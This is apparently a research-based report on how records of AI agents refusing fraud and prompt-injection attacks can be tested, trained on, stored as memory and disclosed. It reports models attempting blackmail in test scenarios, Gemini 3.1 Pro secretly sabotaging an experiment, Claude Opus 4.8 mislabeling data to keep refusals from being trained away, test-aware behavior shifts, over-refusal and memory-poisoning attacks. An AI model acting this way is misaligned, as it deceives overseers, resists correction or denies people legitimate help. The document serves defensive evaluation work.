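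An agent can recognize a test without saying so, so it helps to look inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal signals for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger while Anthropic was training that model. When researchers suppressed the signals, misbehavior increased in some cases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more detailed experiment on the same model. Researchers removed the internal directions associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" while the model worked through the blackmail scenario. The share of runs in which it said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or 7%. Test recognition therefore seems to have contributed to the clean record, but the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the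 runs with those directions removed, often on ethical grounds.

Even the 7% may overstate the role of test recognition. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the neurons in an open model, QwQ-32B, whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested. When they held those neurons at their usual level for other text, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered refusals on those questions only to 54.5%.

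Feng and colleagues traced about half of the total decrease to the fact that suppressing the neurons directly weakened refusal, whatever the model believed about being tested. The missing statements about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease, and unspoken test recognition could explain at most 39% to 47%. These shares come from one model and one set of requests, so they may not apply to Claude. But anyone who suppresses a "test" signal should also check whether this damages the ability to refuse.

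Fraud adds a further difficulty because a good agent should notice that something is fake. An agent can conclude that an auditor is an impostor without concluding that the whole inbox is staged, but an experiment that removes the idea of "fake" may remove both conclusions. In another case from Anthropic's global workspace research, a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model ignored them without comment. A log of its output alone could not show whether it had recognized an attack or overlooked the text. Its internal activity while reading the results was associated with the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had recognized an attack.

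The kind of test an agent suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. When they inserted such thoughts at the start of its reasoning, 10 of 11 shifted compliance in the expected direction. An agent that mistakes a fraudulent email for a test of its abilities may therefore be easier to fool. Suspicion didn't guarantee good behavior in Lynch and colleagues' tests either. Gemini 3.1 Pro said the experiment scenario might be a test in 12 of 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight.

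A firm without access to the model's internals can place staged attacks in a copy of a real inbox, surrounded by plausible names, old conversations and routine work. If the agent then mentions tests much less often but refuses just as often, it probably isn't refusing mainly because it recognizes a test. Real attacks confirmed afterward are even better evidence, although an agent can mistake those for tests too.

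### Memorized attacks

If an agent refuses the fake auditor only because the email resembles attacks from its training, the refusals may stop when the fraudster changes the story. Two new messages would help show whether the agent is relying on memory or has a broader disposition. The first would attempt the same fraud in a different form, such as a shared calendar note asking the agent to copy salary records to a "new benefits provider". The second would repeat the familiar claim of authorization and deadline but ask for something harmless, such as the office address. An agent that relies on the familiar pattern will tend to comply with the disguised fraud and refuse the harmless request.

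Lynch and colleagues exposed a failure by changing one detail of a task. They asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the instructions said that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the instructions said this about the opposite label instead, it was wrong in 3.3%. The material to be labeled was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the stated consequence. A record of accurate labels from the second version would not have revealed this failure.

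Researchers with internal access can also check whether a signal depends on wording. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 500 pairs of responses, each with one response high in a trait and one low in it, and compared how often their chosen signals appeared in the high and low responses. After the rewriting, the gap for conscientiousness hardly changed (from 316 to 329), while the gap for neuroticism shrank from 274 to 151, so the neuroticism signal relied more on particular words. If a signal for "this is fraud" disappeared when someone rewrote the payroll email, that would suggest the agent was relying on memorized phrases.

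### System prompts and new versions

An agent's refusals may depend heavily on its standing instructions. In the 2026 experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted blackmail in 95% of runs normally, but in 10% when its instructions included a line about not endangering human safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never attempted it under any of the five sets of instructions, including one that allowed all strategies.

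A disposition that comes from the instructions is real, but it belongs to the agent as configured, not to the model. The bookkeeper can rely on it as long as nobody edits the instructions. To find out how much the disposition depends on them, the firm can rerun its cases twice, first without the security instructions and then with those instructions plus a competing one, such as "don't bother me with questions". If one sentence in the instructions accounts for most of the refusals, the firm should note that sentence in the record and control who can change it.

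A new model version may have different dispositions even if its name hardly changes. Claude's blackmail rate fell from 96% to zero, a large improvement, but behavior can also get worse. Training on a narrow task can affect unrelated behavior, as it did when GPT-4o learned to write insecure code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which a training set with only 1% misaligned examples reduced honest behavior by more than 20%. When a firm reruns its attacks on a new version, it should therefore cover the full range of conditions.

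A new version of an agent can do better on tests than the last because it recognizes them more often. Feng and colleagues compared OLMo 3, an open model, after three stages of training. It mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages and much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning (training by reward). If April's version of the bookkeeper's agent refuses more staged attacks than March's, she should check whether it also mentions tests more often, and whether the improvement remains when the attacks arrive in ordinary-looking mail.

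## Using and sharing the records without weakening the defense

A developer can train a model on records of refusals, put them in an agent's memory, rerun them as tests, or cite them as evidence of safety. Each of these uses can backfire, and a case the model has trained on is no longer much good as a test.

### Training on refusals

The simplest way to train on refusals is to show a model each attack together with the refusal it should give. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Two of the models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded harmful rose above 20%. When a model learns an answer to one request, it becomes more likely to give the same answer to similar requests. A real auditor's email closely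 resembles a fake auditor's, so this training puts real auditors at particular risk of being refused.

Part of the problem is the stock phrase that opens most refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated this phrase ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the explanation that follows it, and trained copies of four small models on the phrase, the explanation or both. When trained on both, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in one test and 41% in another. When trained on the explanation alone, it answered 71% and 60%. Removing the phrase left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% in one test and raised it from 2% to 6% in another. Explanations that named the specific problem worked better than general ones.

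These were chat requests, but the result supports recording why an agent refused. For training, the quality of the stated reason matters more than whether it caused the refusal, so a reviewer can replace a poor explanation with a better one.

Developers can also add harmless examples that resemble the attacks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that harmless examples built around the words that set off refusals, such as "inject" and "drop" in database work, reduced false refusals more than general harmless examples did. So a developer who trains on the payroll email should also include the real auditors' request.

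The best evidence on manipulation comes from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the more authoritative instruction when two conflict. A second model kept rewriting the attacks to exploit the trained model's current weaknesses. In some tasks, the trained model lost reward for refusing harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions described as not confidential.

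Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score on a test of harmless requests adapted from Tensor Trust barely changed, going from 91% to 90%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

A log of past refusals may be worse training material than freshly written attacks. In this kind of training, a model tries each task several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from an old attack email it refuses every time. The most useful defenses for training are probably those the agent repeats only some of the time.

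Including harmless examples in the training data doesn't guarantee a good result either. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* describes training Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that included both refusals and ordinary tool use. The share of harmful requests the model handled safely rose from 44% to 91%, but its score on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%. A developer therefore has to test how well the model does ordinary work after training, as well as count false alarms.

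### Giving an agent memories of past cases

A firm that can't retrain its model can still give its agent written lessons. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system that does this. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes short lessons. Before the next task, the software adds the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues used shopping tasks on a website to compare memories drawn from successes alone with memories drawn from both successes and failures. Without any memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks. Synapse and AWM are older memory designs.

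| Memory design | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |

Successes alone accounted for 7.5 of ReasoningBank's 10.7-point gain, but the comparison had no version with only failures, which might have done just as well. The test had fewer than 190 tasks, so the 3.2 points gained by adding failures amount to about six tasks and could be due to chance. The older designs gained little or got worse when they received failures, probably because they store examples to copy, whereas ReasoningBank turns a failure into a warning.

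*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested memory against deliberate deception, which the shopping agent did not face. In the attack, an outside agent asks the target to install a tool that steals a confidential file. The targets ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro in four setups, with 20 runs of each setup under each memory condition.

| What the agent remembered | Runs in which the model did not refuse |
|---|---|
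| Nothing | 40% |
| The attack failing | 6% |
| The attack succeeding | 81% |
| Both | 41% or 44%, depending on the order |

A remembered defense therefore protected the agent very well, and a remembered failure harmed it about as much as the defense helped. In one setup that labeled the message as untrusted, a memory of success raised the failure rate from 10% to 80%. This is worrying because an agent that falls for an attack without noticing may well remember it as a completed task. The model that judged outcomes for ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time. Errors at that rate did little harm in shopping, but a single error about an attack could do serious harm.

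The two memories roughly cancelled out in three setups. In the fourth, having both memories raised the failure rate from 55% to 80% or 90%, so a firm shouldn't rely on stored defenses to offset stored failures. Han tested one attack on one model. Every run in the memory experiment was an attack, so the results can't show whether the remembered defense also made the agent refuse honest requests.

A memory can reduce that risk by storing the exception along with the rule. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that screens requests before they reach an agent. Each entry in its memory describes when to block a type of request and when to allow a harmless one that looks similar. The guard wrongly refused 7% to 14% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for two systems that store only dangerous requests.

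When Choi and colleagues removed these paired conditions, false refusals rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. By the formula used earlier for agents A and B, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.2 with the pairs and 1.7 without them. The pairs therefore made the guard more permissive but also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from users rather than injections, and the guard still let through 53% of those that relied on persuasion.

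*SafeCoEvo* (2026) restricts an agent's safety memory to verified, reusable lessons and excludes exact attack text, private data and credentials. For the bookkeeper's agent, a suitable lesson would be: "Before preparing payroll files for an outsider, compare the sender's address with the contact list. If it matches, prepare the files for approval; otherwise, alert the owner."

A lesson is safer if it tells the agent which facts to check rather than which words to treat as warnings. In a small test by Xiao, DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks when a document explicitly warned of a legal hold, but in none when the document only stated the facts behind the hold. The difference disappeared in a second set of tasks, so it may depend on the kind of work.

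Attackers may also try to corrupt the memory. When Choi and colleagues wrote false lessons directly into their guard's store, at a rate of 20%, its false refusals rose from 10.8% to 32.1%, though hardly any more attacks got through. Giving unvetted lessons a tenth of the normal weight brought false refusals back to 10.8%. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a check that estimates the risk of a stored lesson just before the agent reuses it and repairs the lesson if necessary. Lessons still need checking even if the agent retrieves more of them. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that correct examples can protect an agent, but retrieving more memories strengthens the influence of good and bad ones alike.

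Records of ordinary work may be worth keeping too. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, seven models' rates of safe responses to harmful requests rose by 9 to 52 percentage points after they completed 20 routine tasks in the same session, with no loss of tool-use skill on average. Showing them 20 stock refusals instead often produced larger gains but was less reliable. On one benchmark, it cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate of safe responses from 63% to 22%.

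### Turning refusals into regression tests

When a firm reruns refused attacks on each new version of its agent, they serve as regression tests, which check that something still works after a change. The tests should pair each attack with its matching legitimate request so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

These tests lose value as models improve or train on them. OpenAI's training brought GPT-5-Mini to the top of a fixed prompt injection test, but people who adapted their attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. Published attacks are especially likely to end up in training data. *Gate AI* (2026) states that the public attack collections almost certainly appear in the training data of any modern detector built on a large pretrained model.

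Detectors and filters can do much worse on new material. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, the detector that raised so many false alarms in AgentDojo, scored a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one safety filter's accuracy fell from 64.8% on 1,300 public prompts to 24.1% on 145 new ones.

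Memorization probably doesn't explain all of either drop. The new prompts in the 2025 test hid their purpose in a plausible context, while the public ones were openly harmful. The 200 examples that defeated ProtectAI's detector came from a collection about harmful requests in general, but the detector looks for injections.

A firm can keep some cases useful for testing by deciding what each case is for before anyone uses it. Suppose it has 300 attack emails that its agents refused, grouped into 60 families of similar texts. It could use 40 families for training and memory and seal the other 20 for testing. It should divide the record by family, because a random split would put rewordings of the same trick on both sides. The sealed cases become less useful as tests over time, since engineers learn from each failure they examine.

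### What refusals can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the bookkeeper's agent, the main claim might be that a stranger has less than a 1% chance of obtaining the payroll files within a year.

Refusals alone can't support that claim. Suppose the agent has refused all 1,000 staged attacks it faced. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. The firm gets about 240 manipulative emails a year, so at that rate the chance of at least one leak in a year is 51%.

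If the bookkeeper must also approve outgoing files and catches nine in ten of the requests that fool the agent, the chance falls to 7%. But an email that fools the agent may also be unusually convincing to her, and if she catches only half of them, the chance is 30%. Removing the agent's access to the payroll files, as a Safety-III engineer would, brings the chance below 1% much more easily, and the argument then hardly depends on refusals.

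The record is better evidence for smaller claims. It can show that the agent resists common attacks in email text, that it alerts its owner, or that it doesn't send her so many doubtful requests that she stops reading them. One confirmed leak is also enough to refute the claim that "the agent never sends files to unknown addresses". Choi and colleagues say that treating their guard's verdict of "safe" as an assurance of safety is a misuse, and they recommend the guard as one layer among several.

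The safety case should also list the changes that would invalidate its evidence, such as a new model version, a new permission or a new place where strangers can leave text.

### What publication gives away

An attacker can learn from a published refusal what to change. If the bookkeeper's firm reveals that its agent compared the sender's address with the contact list, the next fraudster knows to break into the auditors' mailbox. The researcher who kept rewording Ash's rules used the agent's refusals in the same way. Publishing the attack text is also risky, because an email that failed against one agent may work against a weaker one.

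Secrecy also has drawbacks. Choi and colleagues published their training data partly because a defense whose data stay hidden "cannot be independently reproduced or audited". Their attacks were reworked versions of known prompts, so most of the danger was already public. Publishing a firm's real mail would be riskier because it may contain new attacks and other people's private information.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses |
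|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Researchers, auditors and small firms | Firms with weaker agents; people named in the mail |
| Delayed publication | Researchers, and developers who get time to respond | Firms that meet the attack during the delay |
| Restricted exchange | Members, who can warn one another quickly | Firms and researchers outside the group |
| Totals only | The company that publishes them | Buyers, who can't check them; defenders, who learn little |

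Records from competitions with invented inboxes, such as LLMail-Inject, can be published in full. For real attacks, a delay gives developers time to act. Security researchers often allow a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw, but a fixed period works less well for agents because no single patch protects them all. Developers could instead publish once they have tested the attack and its close variants on their current models. If they wait too long, the record will describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

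A restricted exchange is best for a live campaign, because other firms need to hear about it within hours. McGregor, who wants governments to begin with security incidents, advises them to label these records as AI security data, because the security and product-safety communities have different priorities. He also wants a blameless culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they know the purpose is to prevent a repeat.

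Members of an exchange may not need to share the attack itself. When Choi and colleagues filled their guard's memory using only one method of attack, the guard kept 87% to 88% of its score, on average, in tests with other methods. This suggests that a general lesson can help a firm that never sees the original email, though the result comes from tests on users' harmful requests.

Totals reveal the least to attackers but are the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a vendor tests its agent every month with 100 independent attacks, and each has a 3% chance of working. The chance that all 100 fail in a given month is only 4.8%, but the chance that this happens at least once in a year is 44%. The vendor could then truthfully advertise that "none of 100 attacks succeeded" and leave out the other eleven months.

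The bookkeeper's firm could combine these options. It could remove the names from the payroll email and send it to a trusted exchange the same day, publish yearly totals that include failures, and release the full case after the agent's developer has tested variants of it.

### Checks for an outside judge

Anyone judging a company's record should ask to see the plan for it, dated before the company collected any cases. The plan should define a successful defense, name the agents and channels covered, and give the start and end dates. It should also specify the main measures, as *Gate AI* did for each of its datasets. Without such a plan, a company can stop counting after a good month or decide that an embarrassing failure was out of scope.

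The report should then give the failures, false alarms and unclear cases from the same period as the defenses. False alarms are the most likely to be left out, since *Gate AI* found that competing detectors' published results included the false-alarm rate less often than any other measure. The judge should also ask how the company labeled unclear cases. In Han's main experiment, a model judged each of 1,200 runs twice, and people decided the 91 runs where its two judgments differed.

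The judge should personally draw and check a random sample of the original logs. If 5% of the entries have the wrong label, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The company can give the judge the same coded names and addresses that its own reviewers see.

A sample of the log can't reveal entries that the company deleted. To detect deletions, the judge can have someone send the agent 20 staged attacks without telling the staff who keep the log, then check whether all 20 appear in it. If the company drops one entry in five at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one staged attack will be missing. The company can also give the judge a hash of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file, as soon as the day ends. If anyone edits the log later, the hash will no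 longer match.
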